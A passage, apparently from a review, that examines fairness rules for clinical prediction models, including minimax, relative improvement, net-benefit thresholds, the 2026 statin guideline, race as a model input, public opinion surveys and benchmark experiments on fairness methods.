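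Hospitals can also exclude individual patients from a model's use instead of whole groups. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, describe methods that detect when a patient differs from the training data or a prediction is too uncertain, and refer that patient to a clinician. This helps when the badly served patients don't fit a familiar category. But the detection methods can fail for the same unusual patients as the model itself, so Goetz and colleagues want a clinician involved whenever the result directly affects a patient. They also worry about repeatedly excluding people from marginalized groups. Excluding men from a breast cancer model has a biological basis, but excluding a social group may mean using the effects of past neglect to justify more of it.

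### Who counts as worst off

Men with breast cancer, unlike women, have no model, and they are 35% more likely to die of the disease. Vandersluis and Savulescu still give women priority because women are generally more disadvantaged in society. A minimax rule, which is based only on errors, could favour men. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of disadvantage its model should address.

Which group is worst served can depend on the measure, even within a single set of results. Suppose a model finds 60 of 100 sick patients in one group of 1,000 and 18 of 20 in another group of 1,000. The first group is worse off in sensitivity, at 60% against 90%. But if benefit means the number of sick patients found per 1,000 members, the second group is worse off, and the rule of helping the worst-off group first would keep directing resources there even though the model has already found nearly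 all of its sick patients. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) shows that this version of the rule leads to the same choice as equal opportunity when the condition is equally common in both groups, but can lead to a different one when it isn't. Sensitivity seems the better measure here, because healthy people gain nothing from a model that looks for the sick.

Errors in the recorded diagnoses can hide the worst-served group. Starke, De Clercq and Elger (2021), in *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning*, note that doctors are much more likely to diagnose schizophrenia in Black Americans with symptoms of mood disorders than in white patients with similar symptoms. A model that reproduced these diagnoses would appear accurate for the patients it misdiagnosed. For this reason, Martinez and colleagues limit their method to problems with trustworthy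 labels.

Error rates are hard to estimate for small groups. If a model is wrong about 8 of 20 patients in one subgroup, its true error rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. A minimax rule might then reduce accuracy for other groups to help one that only looked worst by chance.

### How much loss for how much gain

Moving from X to Y causes 60 more errors in group A and prevents 40 in group B. Some people would accept that trade-off, but minimax can require much worse ones. If another model, W, has error rates of 24% for A and 25% for B, it must be chosen over Y under minimax, although switching from Y to W causes 80 more errors in A and prevents only 10 in B.

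The Priority View gives the worse-off group extra weight but not unlimited weight. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* expresses this as a rule that multiplies the worse-off group's result by some number *k* greater than 1 before adding the other group's. When the rule is applied to errors, Y is better than X if *k* is above 1.5, and W is better than Y only if *k* is above 8. A hospital that counted an error in group B as three times as bad would choose Y over both X and W. There is no formula for *k*, but choosing a value at least makes people state how much the loss to A matters.

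Diana and colleagues offer another way to limit the loss. The developer caps every group's error slightly above the lowest achievable level and picks the most accurate model under that cap. With a cap of 25%, the hospital must use W, and the average error is 24.5%. Raising the cap to 26% lets the hospital use Y, and the average error falls to 21%. The changes in accuracy can be large in real models. When Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care, accuracy rose from 19% to 73% for the worst-served group and fell from about 90% to 76% on average.

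### Groups whose outcomes are hard to predict

Some groups may remain hard to predict whatever developers do. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that differences between groups are unavoidable where part of the error is irreducible. A minimax rule can prioritize a hard-to-predict group permanently, reducing accuracy for every other group in return for tiny improvements for that one.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, suggest judging each group by how much of its possible improvement the model achieves:

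relative improvement = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

The rule then chooses the model with the highest relative improvement for whichever group has the lowest. If doctors without a model are wrong about 40% of patients in both groups, and the best achievable errors are 10% for A and 25% for B, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B | Lower of the two |
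|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Model Y | 80% | 93% | 80% |
| Model W | 53% | 100% | 53% |

This rule chooses Y, whereas minimax chooses W. If the baseline is among the options, the rule also never leaves a group worse off than the baseline would, because the baseline gives every group a relative improvement of zero and the chosen model must do at least as well for each group.

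Han and colleagues tested the rule on income data from North Dakota, where using age could improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. A competing method, which minimizes the largest shortfall from each group's best achievable error, achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but made predictions for white workers worse than the baseline. Relative improvement gave each group 57% of its possible improvement. Large differences like this may be common, since the possible improvement differed by a factor of at least 1.25 in 73% of their 400 comparisons across American states, though they did not test medical data.

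Relative improvement has a weakness in medicine because the best achievable error depends on what the hospital has recorded. The protected patients in the invented ward are hard to predict because their records are sparse, so a model could achieve 100% of the possible improvement for them and still miss most of their emergencies. A hospital should therefore try better inputs before deciding that a group is intrinsically hard to predict.

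## The case for judging models by the outcomes of treatment decisions

Parity rules and minimax rules both depend on error rates, which measure how often a model is wrong but not what happens to patients afterwards. Some researchers therefore think error rates are the wrong thing to equalize. They argue that patients need good decisions about tests and treatment, so a hospital should make the decisions that serve each group best and judge its models by the results. Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, call this approach consequentialist because it means judging an algorithm by its effects on people, not by its inputs or by whether some statistic is equal across groups.

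### When to treat

Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of having a condition. Treatment brings a benefit if the patient has it and a harm if not, both compared with leaving the patient untreated. Treatment is worthwhile when

*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × harm

Rearranging this gives *p* / (1 − *p*) > harm / benefit. The two sides are equal when the risk is

*t* = harm / (harm + benefit)

so *t* is the best decision threshold. If treating a sick patient does nine times as much good as treating a healthy patient does harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Among ten patients at exactly 10% risk, one gains nine units and the other nine lose one unit each, so treating them all makes no difference on balance.

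The formula for the treatment threshold doesn't include the patient's group, so if the benefit and harm of treatment are the same for everyone, the threshold should be too. Equalizing error rates usually requires setting different thresholds for different groups.

Coots and colleagues show what this would mean for lung cancer screening, using risk estimates for people in an American screening trial. The recommended threshold for a CT scan is a 2% risk.

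| Group | Cancers missed at the 2% threshold | Threshold at which about 15% are missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 28% | 1.3% |
| White | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 10% | 2.3% |

With the thresholds in the last column, a Hispanic patient at 1.2% risk would get a scan likely to do more harm than good, and a Black patient at 2.2% risk would not get a scan likely to help. Black men have the highest lung cancer rate of any group of American men, so a fairness rule that denies some of them a useful scan is hard to defend.

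The threshold works only if the scores are calibrated. If a model overestimates risk for one group, a patient in that group who scores 10% may really have a 6% risk, so a doctor who applies the 10% threshold would be treating that group at a true risk of 6%. Supporters of this approach therefore emphasize calibration in each group and accept that it usually leaves error rates unequal.

### Net benefit

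The same reasoning gives a way to score a model. Its total value is the benefit multiplied by the number of true positives (TP), minus the harm multiplied by the number of false positives (FP). Dividing by the benefit and by the number of patients, *n*, and replacing harm / benefit with *t* / (1 − *t*), gives

net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t* / (1 − *t*)

A net benefit of 0.08 is as good as finding 80 sick patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms. If people disagree about the right threshold, researchers can plot a decision curve, which shows the net benefit over a range of thresholds.

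The table below applies the formula to groups A and B from the earlier example, each with 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick.

| | Sick patients found | False alarms | Net benefit at a 10% threshold | Net benefit at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original model | 90 | 90 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| A, lowered to meet equalized odds | 70 | 90 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| B, original model | 70 | 90 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
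| B, raised to 90% sensitivity | 90 | 405 | 0.045 | 0.069 |

At a 10% threshold, equalized odds lowers A's net benefit from 0.080 to 0.060, while B's stays at 0.060. Raising B's sensitivity to 90% instead would lower B's net benefit to 0.045, because the 20 extra cases detected add 0.020 but the 315 extra false alarms subtract 0.035. If false alarms are less harmful and the threshold is 5%, raising B's sensitivity makes B slightly better off. The gain and the loss balance at a threshold of about 6%.

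Judging by net benefit doesn't require the hospital to close the remaining gap between A and B, but it does put a value on better data for B. If better data brought B up to A's original performance, B's net benefit would rise from 0.060 to 0.080.

### Statins

The conflict between equal error rates and good decisions has been clearest for statins, which lower cholesterol. Under the American guidelines in force until 2026, doctors considered a statin for patients whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke was above 7.5%, and a high-intensity statin above 20%. The thresholds came from randomized trials and marked the risks above which the expected benefits exceeded the side effects. The official calculator, the pooled cohort equations, misjudged risk by different amounts for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. Some scientists proposed recalibrating it for each group, and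 others proposed equalizing its error rates across groups, a standard called equalized odds.

Researchers compared the two remedies using records of 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 from six long-running American heart studies. None of these people had a history of heart attack or stroke or was taking statins at the start. The researchers trained their models on 80% of the records, used 10% for recalibration and kept 10% for testing. They compared three kinds of model:

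- The unconstrained model was an ordinary logistic regression that used age, sex, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking, diabetes and body mass index.
- The recalibrated model took the unconstrained model's scores and adjusted them separately for each group to match the risks observed in that group.
- The equalized-odds model had a penalty during training for differences between groups in false positives and missed cases at the 7.5% and 20% thresholds.

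The researchers then calculated the actual risk of patients whose scores were exactly at a guideline threshold, the threshold doctors would use in practice.

| Model | Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | Actual risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Equalized odds | 4.2% | 43.6% |

The equalized-odds model brought error rates closer together. At the 7.5% threshold, the standard deviation of the four groups' false positive rates fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. But a doctor who followed the guidelines with this model would have offered statins to people with a risk of only about 4%, and would not have considered a high-intensity statin until the risk reached about 44% (plausible range 33% to 54%), well above the guideline threshold of 20%. The researchers calculated these thresholds and didn't follow real prescriptions,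 so the harm to patients is inferred.

The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.827 to 0.822. A developer who checked only the AUROC and the gaps between groups would have considered the equalized-odds model a success.

Recalibration also had drawbacks. At the 7.5% threshold it improved calibration for every group but nearly doubled the spread in missed-case rates. At the 20% threshold it made calibration worse for some groups. Black men with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 17% before recalibration and 27% afterwards, possibly because the researchers had few high-risk patients to recalibrate with. The researchers recommend recalibrating by group only when a model needs it, and checking calibration at the thresholds doctors use.

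### The equations and thresholds in use in 2026

These thresholds are now out of date. In March 2026, a new guideline replaced the 2018 one, according to the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026). (Dyslipidemia means unhealthy levels of fats in the blood.) Doctors now estimate risk with the PREVENT equations, which leave out race and add kidney function. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarize the new thresholds:

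| Ten-year risk | Advice |
|---|---|
| Under 3% | Healthy habits; a statin is reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 with high cholesterol or a 30-year risk of at least 10% |
| 3% to under 5% | Consider a statin after a discussion between doctor and patient |
| 5% to under 10% | Start a statin of at least moderate intensity |
| 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

The new thresholds are lower largely because the scores are lower. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a pocket version of the guideline, states that PREVENT's estimates are 40% to 50% lower than the old ones for the same patient and more accurate in every demographic group. A patient who scored 7.5% on the old equations would therefore now score roughly 4%.

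Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, estimated the effect of each change from national health survey data on 24,199 adults. Switching to PREVENT while keeping the 7.5% threshold would have cut the number of adults taking or firmly recommended a statin by 10.4 million. Lowering the threshold to 5% restored 7.4 million of them, for a net fall of 3.0 million. If weaker recommendations also count, the number rises by 20.8 million, mostly because of the new 30-year risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a separate analysis, limited to adults without cardiovascular disease who were not already on treatment, that found an increase of nearly 25 million.

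The change of thresholds also creates a practical problem for error-rate constraints. The equalized-odds model in the statin experiment was trained with a penalty for unequal error rates at 7.5% and 20%, so developers would have to retrain it to equalize errors at 3%, 5% and 10%. They could apply the new thresholds to a well-calibrated model without retraining it.

### Equal net benefit is not equal health

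Even if net benefit is the right measure, requiring it to be equal in every group would be a mistake, because it depends on how common the condition is. A perfect model has a net benefit equal to the prevalence, so it would score 0.05 in a group where 5% of people get the disease and 0.20 where 20% do. The second group would look better served, although it is much sicker. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in both groups but harms the second group far more.

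Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct for this by including the health that each group starts with:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × (TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t* / (1 − *t*))

Here π is the share of the group that gets the condition, and λ is the fraction of the harm that treatment prevents. The score is 1 if nobody gets the condition and nobody is treated, and 0 if everybody gets it and nobody is treated.

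Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on two models built from UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. The first predicts type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors can refer people at 15% risk or more to a diet and exercise programme. The researchers assumed that the programme prevents 58% of cases. The results below are for 477,558 people, and the scores are per 10,000.

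| Policy | Asian | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 9,380 | 9,572 | 9,679 | 9,801 |
| Use a model that includes ethnicity | 9,435 | 9,597 | 9,690 | 9,808 |

The Asian group gained 55 points and the white group gained seven, so the gap between them shrank from 421 to 373. Every group benefited, but nearly 90% of the gap remained because it comes from differences in how often people get diabetes, which a referral model can do little about. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25 points, but by harming both groups with needless referrals.

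The second model chooses people for lung cancer scans. When the population was divided into fifths by deprivation, the model slightly improved the score in every fifth, with the largest gain in the most deprived. With enough scanners, there is no conflict between groups. The population's score is the weighted average of the groups' scores, so choosing the best model and threshold for each group also gives the best score for the population.

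The conflict appears when scans are limited. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues capped them at 3% of the population, when the model would otherwise have recommended them for almost 5%. Among the policies on the Pareto front, shifting scans towards the most deprived fifth could raise that group's score by up to 4.2 points, while the population's score fell by at most 0.8. This implies that everyone else lost about two points on average. The outcome approach shows the trade-off, but the hospital still has to decide whether to accept it. A supporter of priority for the worst off would probably do so.

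*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) compared net benefit between groups for a model that predicts which patients will still be getting opioid prescriptions three to six months after surgery. Researchers had developed the model with records from 41,929 Stanford patients, and Naderalvojoud and colleagues tested it on 397,150 American veterans. The AUROC was 0.70 for veterans overall and averaged 0.69 across subgroups, with little variation, so the model looked fair by that measure.

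Measured by net benefit, however, the model's usefulness differed between patient groups. In the general patient population, it was more useful than treating everyone as high risk at thresholds above about 20%. For patients who had taken opioids before surgery, it was more useful only above about 50%. Naderalvojoud and colleagues regard this as a disparity and suggest training separate models for patients with and without earlier opioid use.

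Part of the difference is arithmetic, however. Flagging everyone has a net benefit of zero when the threshold equals the prevalence, so a crossing point of 50% implies that about half of these patients went on to prolonged use. A doctor who would offer extra support at 20% risk should offer it to all of them and doesn't need a model. Naderalvojoud and colleagues also propose parity in standardized net benefit, which is net benefit divided by prevalence, as a test of fairness. This seems useful as a diagnostic check, but requiring it would again encourage levelling down.

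### Benefits that differ between groups

The argument for a single threshold assumes that treatment helps and harms everyone equally. If it doesn't, the best threshold differs between groups. If the benefit in the earlier example were four times the harm for one group instead of nine times, that group's threshold would be 20% instead of 10%. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues allow both λ and *t* to vary by group, although their examples use the same values for everyone. Separate values are sometimes unnecessary. For example, Diao and colleagues note that statins reduce heart attacks and strokes by similar proportions in women and men.

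It matters why the benefit differs. One lung screening model ranks people by the years of life that a scan is likely to gain them. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, which researchers attribute to income, geography and other social conditions. The model may therefore give a Black patient lower priority than another patient with the same risk of cancer because of past disadvantage. Coots and colleagues treat this as a possible bias in the outcome that the model predicts. It is also a deeper objection to maximizing outcomes, because the result could seem unjust even if life-years were measured perfectly. A hospital could count cancer deaths avoided instead of life-years, but this would be a moral choice about which benefits count.

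### The dispute over race as an input

If the goal is accurate risk estimates for every group, it seems natural to include race in the model when it improves predictions, as Paulus and Kent recommend. Opponents say race is a poor stand-in for things like income, access to care and exposure to pollution, and that putting it in a formula encourages doctors to think of race as biological.

Coots and colleagues used diabetes screening as an example to test how much including race in a model improves decisions. Using survey data on about 18,000 American adults, they trained one model on age and body mass index and another on those variables plus race and ethnicity. The model without race underestimated risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for white patients, so it would have failed to recommend a blood test for some Asian patients who needed one. Yet including race increased the total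 value of the screening decisions by only 0.2%. Both models made the same recommendation for 94% of people, and most of the others were close to the threshold, where testing and not testing are almost equally good.

The British diabetes results are less reassuring, because including ethnicity gave the Asian group 32 more points per 10,000 than leaving it out, more than half of that group's total gain of 55. Different thresholds may explain this. Coots and colleagues used a 1.5% risk, appropriate for a cheap blood test, so most people at substantial risk qualified under either model. The British programme began at 15%, and a model that underestimates Asian patients' risk will leave more of them below that threshold. So the value of including race depends on the decision, and a large calibration error doesn't always mean a large loss.

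Including race in a model can also make its predictions less accurate. A heart failure score used in American hospitals assigns Black patients a lower risk of dying in hospital, other things being equal, because they died less often in the data used to build it. Coots and colleagues suggest that the Black patients in those data may have been unusually healthy, since patients who already had a cardiologist were more likely to be admitted to cardiology, and Black patients were less likely to have one. The score could then underestimate risk at a hospital that serves poorer patients.

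Better measurements sometimes make the dispute unnecessary. Older equations for kidney function gave Black patients a higher estimate than white patients with the same blood test result. Critics objected that this made Black patients look healthier than they were and delayed specialist care and transplants. Many hospitals responded by using the white patients' formula for everyone, which tended to underestimate Black patients' kidney function and risked unnecessary treatment. Researchers have since replaced race with a second blood marker, cystatin C, and the new estimates are approximately calibrated for both groups. A calculator that predicts whether a woman can safely give birth vaginally after a caesarean has also dropped race. Its overall accuracy changed little, but its developers didn't report accuracy for each racial group.

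PREVENT's developers replaced race with an index of deprivation in the patient's zip code, and report that the equations are well calibrated for Black patients. Diao and colleagues, who used the basic version without the index, found that the share of Black adults taking or firmly recommended a statin fell by 4.3 percentage points under the new guideline, compared with 1.5 points for white adults. They attribute this mainly to the removal of race, and worry that it will widen the treatment gap, because Black Americans already die of cardiovascular disease more often and are less likely to get statins at the same level of risk. Coots and colleagues argue the opposite about an earlier analysis of PREVENT. They note that the old equations overestimated risk for every group, and that the people who lose a recommendation are mostly near the threshold, so many of them may lose little. Which side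 is right depends on how well PREVENT is calibrated for Black patients whose risk is close to 3%, 5% or 10%, which can't be judged from the number of people who qualify.

### Who sets the weights

Every threshold reflects a judgment about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. The new 3% threshold for statins, for example, implies that about 32 needless treatments are acceptable for each useful one. Different people make this judgment, and not always openly.

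A guideline panel set the statin threshold at 3%, and Guideline Central gives two main reasons for the choice. In randomized trials, the benefits of statins exceeded the harms for people with a ten-year event rate of at least 3%. The new threshold would also make about as many Americans eligible for a discussion about statins as the old 5% threshold did. The first reason follows from the formula, but the second is about continuity and has nothing to do with whether treatment helps a particular patient.

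Hospitals set the thresholds for their own alert systems, and often give the number of nurses as much weight as the value of an alert. Companies make many of the other choices. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026) introduces a Swedish survey of physicians and the public about the lowest sensitivity and specificity they would accept. The paper notes that developers largely set the performance targets, and that it is often unclear how much they consider the systems' users.

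Patients can also set the weights. The American guideline leaves the decision to a discussion between doctor and patient when the risk is between 3% and 5%. One patient may hate taking a daily pill, and another may have watched a parent die of a heart attack at 50. They can choose differently at the same risk and both make a good decision. If such preferences are more common in one group than in another, error rates will differ between the groups even when every patient has chosen well, and the difference would be unfair under a parity rule.

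### How people weigh equality against accuracy

People's views about equality and accuracy depend heavily on the question they are asked. *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,750 American adults. About 80% wanted their physician to use all available information, including race, and 20% wanted race left out. Opposition was higher among Hispanic (30%) and Black (29%) respondents than among Asian and white respondents (17% each). For a cancer risk model, 9% were uncomfortable with the use of race, 22% with zip code and 39% with income, so replacing race with neighbourhood deprivation may not win more trust. Discomfort with race rose to 31% if doctors used it without asking, yet only 9% of respondents remembered being told that their race had influenced a medical decision.

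In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) showed 1,975 American adults pairs of algorithms for lending, insurance and healthcare. In each pair, one algorithm was more accurate and the other had a more equal impact on different groups. When the equal-impact algorithm was five percentage points less accurate, people chose it 65% of the time. Support fell to 56% when the loss was 10 points and to 39% when it was 20. The pattern was similar in healthcare, where people chose the equal-impact algorithm 52% of the time overall. Democrats chose it twice as often as Republicans, and women and Black respondents chose it more often than men and white respondents.

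Whether the service was scarce or plentiful made no difference to the respondents, although Paulus and Kent and other researchers think this matters a great deal. Respondents saw each algorithm's overall accuracy and how much more likely the disadvantaged group was to be misclassified, but they couldn't tell whether equality came from helping that group or from harming everyone else. The results are therefore weak evidence of support for levelling down. In a second experiment, about loans, Mourali and colleagues gave actual error rates, and equality visibly helped women by cutting their wrongful refusals from 25% to 15%. Support was 83% when overall accuracy fell by two points, but only 15% when it fell by 15 points.

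Patients seem to put performance first when they choose their own care. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between visits in which an AI system would diagnose a rash. Respondents were 32 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. They were 12 points more likely to choose one if the training data represented the whole population than if they had no information about the data. They were no less likely to choose an AI trained mostly on wealthy white men than one whose training data they knew nothing about.

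Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, separated concern about equality from concern about the disadvantaged group. About 9,000 people compared human or algorithmic decision-makers who granted loans or released defendants before trial. They saw the false positive rates for white people and for minorities, and the rate of defaults or crimes. The gap between the two false positive rates mattered least. In the pretrial scenario, respondents valued closing a 20-point gap about as much as cutting both groups' rates by three points. But they gave about a third more weight to errors against minorities than to errors against white people. These were not medical decisions, but the preference is closer to giving priority to the worse-off group than to wanting equality for its own sake.

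## How large the accuracy loss is in experiments on clinical data

Researchers have tested fairness methods on real medical records and images and measured how much accuracy the models lost. Most of these experiments showed a loss, and a few showed none. The result depends on how strictly the method enforces equality between groups and on which model the researchers use for comparison.

### The older benchmarks

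The largest experiments date from 2020 to 2022. They are best read as history, because they used smaller neural networks than developers would choose today. Pfohl and colleagues tested their penalties on three American databases:

| Database | Patients | Outcomes predicted | Traits compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford hospital records | 198,644 | Death in hospital, a stay of seven days or more, readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |
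| Optum insurance claims | 8,074,571 | A stay of seven days or more, readmission within 30 days | Sex, age |
| MIMIC-III intensive care records | 26,170 | Death in intensive care, death in hospital, an intensive care stay of over three days, one of over seven days | Race (white or other), sex, age |

The experiments cover 25 combinations of database, outcome and trait. The Optum data did not include race, and the MIMIC-III data had few outcomes in the smaller racial groups, so most of the evidence about race comes from the Stanford data. For each outcome, the researchers tried 50 configurations of an ordinary neural network and kept the best. They then retrained it with six penalties, each at ten strengths.

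The ordinary models already served some groups much better than others. These are the results for readmission at Stanford:

| Group | Patients | AUROC without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 29,460 | 0.78 |
| Black | 7,813 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic | 33,742 | 0.77 |
| Other | 20,270 | 0.80 |
| White | 107,359 | 0.71 |

White patients made up more than half of the data, but the model ranked them less accurately than it ranked any other group except Black patients. A rule that closed these gaps would therefore have had to improve predictions for White patients too, or make them worse for Asian and Hispanic patients.

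As Pfohl and colleagues increased the strength of the penalties for equal opportunity and equalized odds, performance fell steadily for every group, with few exceptions, and the predicted risks drifted away from the observed ones. They show most of these losses as curves, so the direction is clearer than the size. In the readmission model, they used an equal opportunity penalty to reduce the difference between men and women, but their measure of that difference rose from 0.0056 to 0.0069 at the highest strength.

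Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. Some made little difference to accuracy, and one raised the AUROC for Black patients, the worst-served group in the readmission model, from 0.66 to 0.69. This is the study's best evidence that a fairness penalty doesn't always lower accuracy, but it is weak. The researchers tested the model on a tenth of the patients, which would include about 780 Black patients, of whom only about 45 would have been readmitted. The gain of 0.03 could therefore be partly chance.

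They caution that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off. A penalty keeps pulling the groups' scores together even when the difference between them is already small, whereas a constraint can stop at an agreed tolerance.

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) compared nine methods on two large public collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Some methods were designed to achieve equalized odds, others to improve performance for the worst-served group. The simplest was data balancing, which repeats images from smaller groups during training until every group appears equally often. The models had to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture, or the absence of any abnormality, and the researchers compared their performance across patients grouped by race, sex and age.

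No method did significantly better than data balancing for the worst-served group. Two of the methods meant to help that group did worse, and their predicted risks were less reliable. Data balancing sometimes beat ordinary training, and it sometimes beat training a separate model for each group, perhaps because separate models have fewer images to learn from.

The researchers then tested three of the equalized-odds methods at increasing penalty strengths. At high strengths the gaps in sensitivity and specificity disappeared, but AUROC dropped sharply and calibration got worse. No group gained on any measure at any strength, except that sensitivity sometimes rose while specificity fell. For their final models, the researchers kept whichever version had the best AUROC for its worst-served group. These versions had weak penalties, which left the gaps open. A developer who cared most about the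 worst-served group would therefore have used almost no equalized-odds penalty.

Zong and colleagues' MEDFAIR benchmark compared eleven algorithms, including ordinary training, on a broader sample of ten image sets, which ranged from chest X-rays to brain scans and photographs of skin. No fairness algorithm significantly outperformed ordinary training. The result was the same when the researchers trained a model on images from one source and tested it on images from another, as happens when a hospital buys a model built elsewhere.

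This result is weaker evidence of a loss than it may seem, because it shows that the algorithms failed to help, not that they did harm. Some of the collections were also small. One had 110 brain scans and another had 308 lung scans, and even a useful method would be unlikely to produce a significant improvement on so few patients.

### Newer tests of fairness methods

More recent experiments show that a fairness result can easily depend on a few patients. In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026) used a small public dataset of 768 women of Pima Indian heritage to build a model meant to detect diabetes equally well at every age. In adversarial debiasing, one part of a neural network is trained to predict the patient's age group from the network's internal summary of her record, and training adjusts the summary until those predictions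 fail. But age is a risk factor for diabetes, so hiding it may remove useful information.

The researchers compared this network with an ordinary logistic regression on 154 test patients:

| Age | Women with diabetes | Found by the ordinary model | Found by the debiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| 30 to 50 | 29 | 19 | 19 |
| Over 50 | 9 | 5 | 7 |

Sensitivity rose by 22.22 percentage points for women over 50, from 56% to 78%, and fell by 6.25 points for women under 30. These changes reflect only two more women detected in the older group and one fewer in the younger. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest sensitivity widened from 10 points to 22, because the oldest group moved from lowest to highest. Under a parity rule this would be a step backwards, although the model found one more woman with diabetes overall, with two more false alarms.

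When Yata and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other random divisions of the data, the effect mostly disappeared. Average sensitivity for women over 50 was 74% with the ordinary model and 73% with the debiased one. The average gap shrank from 33 points to 30, but this change means little because the standard deviation between divisions was about 27 points. The gap narrowed in three divisions, widened in one and stayed the same in one.

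The main comparison has two further problems. The researchers chose the strength of the debiasing using results from the test patients, which tends to overstate the chosen model's performance. They also changed the type of model and the fairness method at the same time. In their tuning runs, the neural network found 35 of the 54 women with diabetes without debiasing and 34 at the chosen strength. (The main results give 35, not 34, for the debiased network.) The debiasing may therefore have added nothing.

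The other common approach is to adjust the thresholds of a trained model. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested the Fairlearn toolkit's threshold tool on data from eight settings, including lending and criminal justice. The health data covered 15,830 people in the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a survey of American households. The models predicted who would use a lot of health care, and Narla applied demographic parity and equalized odds separately across racial groups.

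| Model | Gap in share flagged, before | After the demographic parity rule | Gap in error rates, before | After the equalized odds rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.9 points | 1.3 | 3.4 points | 3.0 |
| Gradient boosting | 9.2 points | 1.3 | 5.6 points | 3.9 |
| Random forest | 8.9 points | 25.3 | 5.3 points | 7.1 |

The random forest got worse because it had nearly memorized its training data, and the tool set its thresholds using those same data. When Narla set thresholds with records that the model hadn't seen, the demographic parity rule narrowed the random forest's gap from 8.6 points to 3.7. The equalized odds rule had little to correct and achieved little.

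Accuracy fell by 7 to 13 percentage points across the three models, but much of that loss may come from a change in threshold rather than from the fairness adjustment. The original models used the standard threshold of 50%, while the adjusted ones used thresholds that maximized balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. In the invented ward, a 50% threshold would flag nobody, and a 20% threshold maximizes balanced accuracy. Moving from 50% to 20% lowers accuracy from 90% to 82% without any fairness rule, and makes the model far more useful. Narla acknowledges that the study mixed the effects of the threshold change and the fairness adjustment, and that separating them would require another comparison.

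Published medical studies of fairness methods give a much more favourable impression than the benchmarks do. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. The original researchers reported success in 30 of them, failure in three and no effect in two.

The review by Gadhoumi and colleagues doesn't refute the benchmarks, because each study's researchers defined success for themselves. The review found no shared definition or threshold, and no study had consulted patients or clinicians about how much improvement would matter. A study that narrowed a gap by making the better-served group worse off could count as a success. The reviewers also suspect that researchers publish failures less often. Many studies used methods other than parity constraints, such as adding race to a model,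 removing it, or correcting the recorded outcome. Only three of the 35 studies measured fairness by equalized odds and six by equal opportunity, so the review provides little evidence about how much accuracy is lost by equalizing error rates.

### Experiments that found little or no loss

Some recent methods have improved accuracy for nearly every group. *MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses diagnoses that combine several kinds of data, such as two types of eye scan for glaucoma. A network trained on both scans tends to rely on the one it learns from faster and neglect the other. If the neglected scan matters more for some patients, the network will diagnose them less accurately.

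MultiFair tracks the AUROC for each group and each kind of data during training. It makes larger adjustments to the parts of the network that are learning slowly and to those where some groups lag behind, and it adds a penalty for differences in AUROC between groups. The fairness steps apply only when the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups exceeds a set limit.

MultiFair is best compared with CGGM, the method it extends, which balances the kinds of data but ignores patient groups. The results below are for 3,000 test patients, averaged over repeated training runs. Sensitivity is measured at a false positive rate of 10%.

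| Group | AUROC, CGGM | AUROC, MultiFair | Sensitivity, CGGM | Sensitivity, MultiFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.873 | 0.881 | 69.2% | 68.4% |
| Women | 0.839 | 0.844 | 62.5% | 65.2% |
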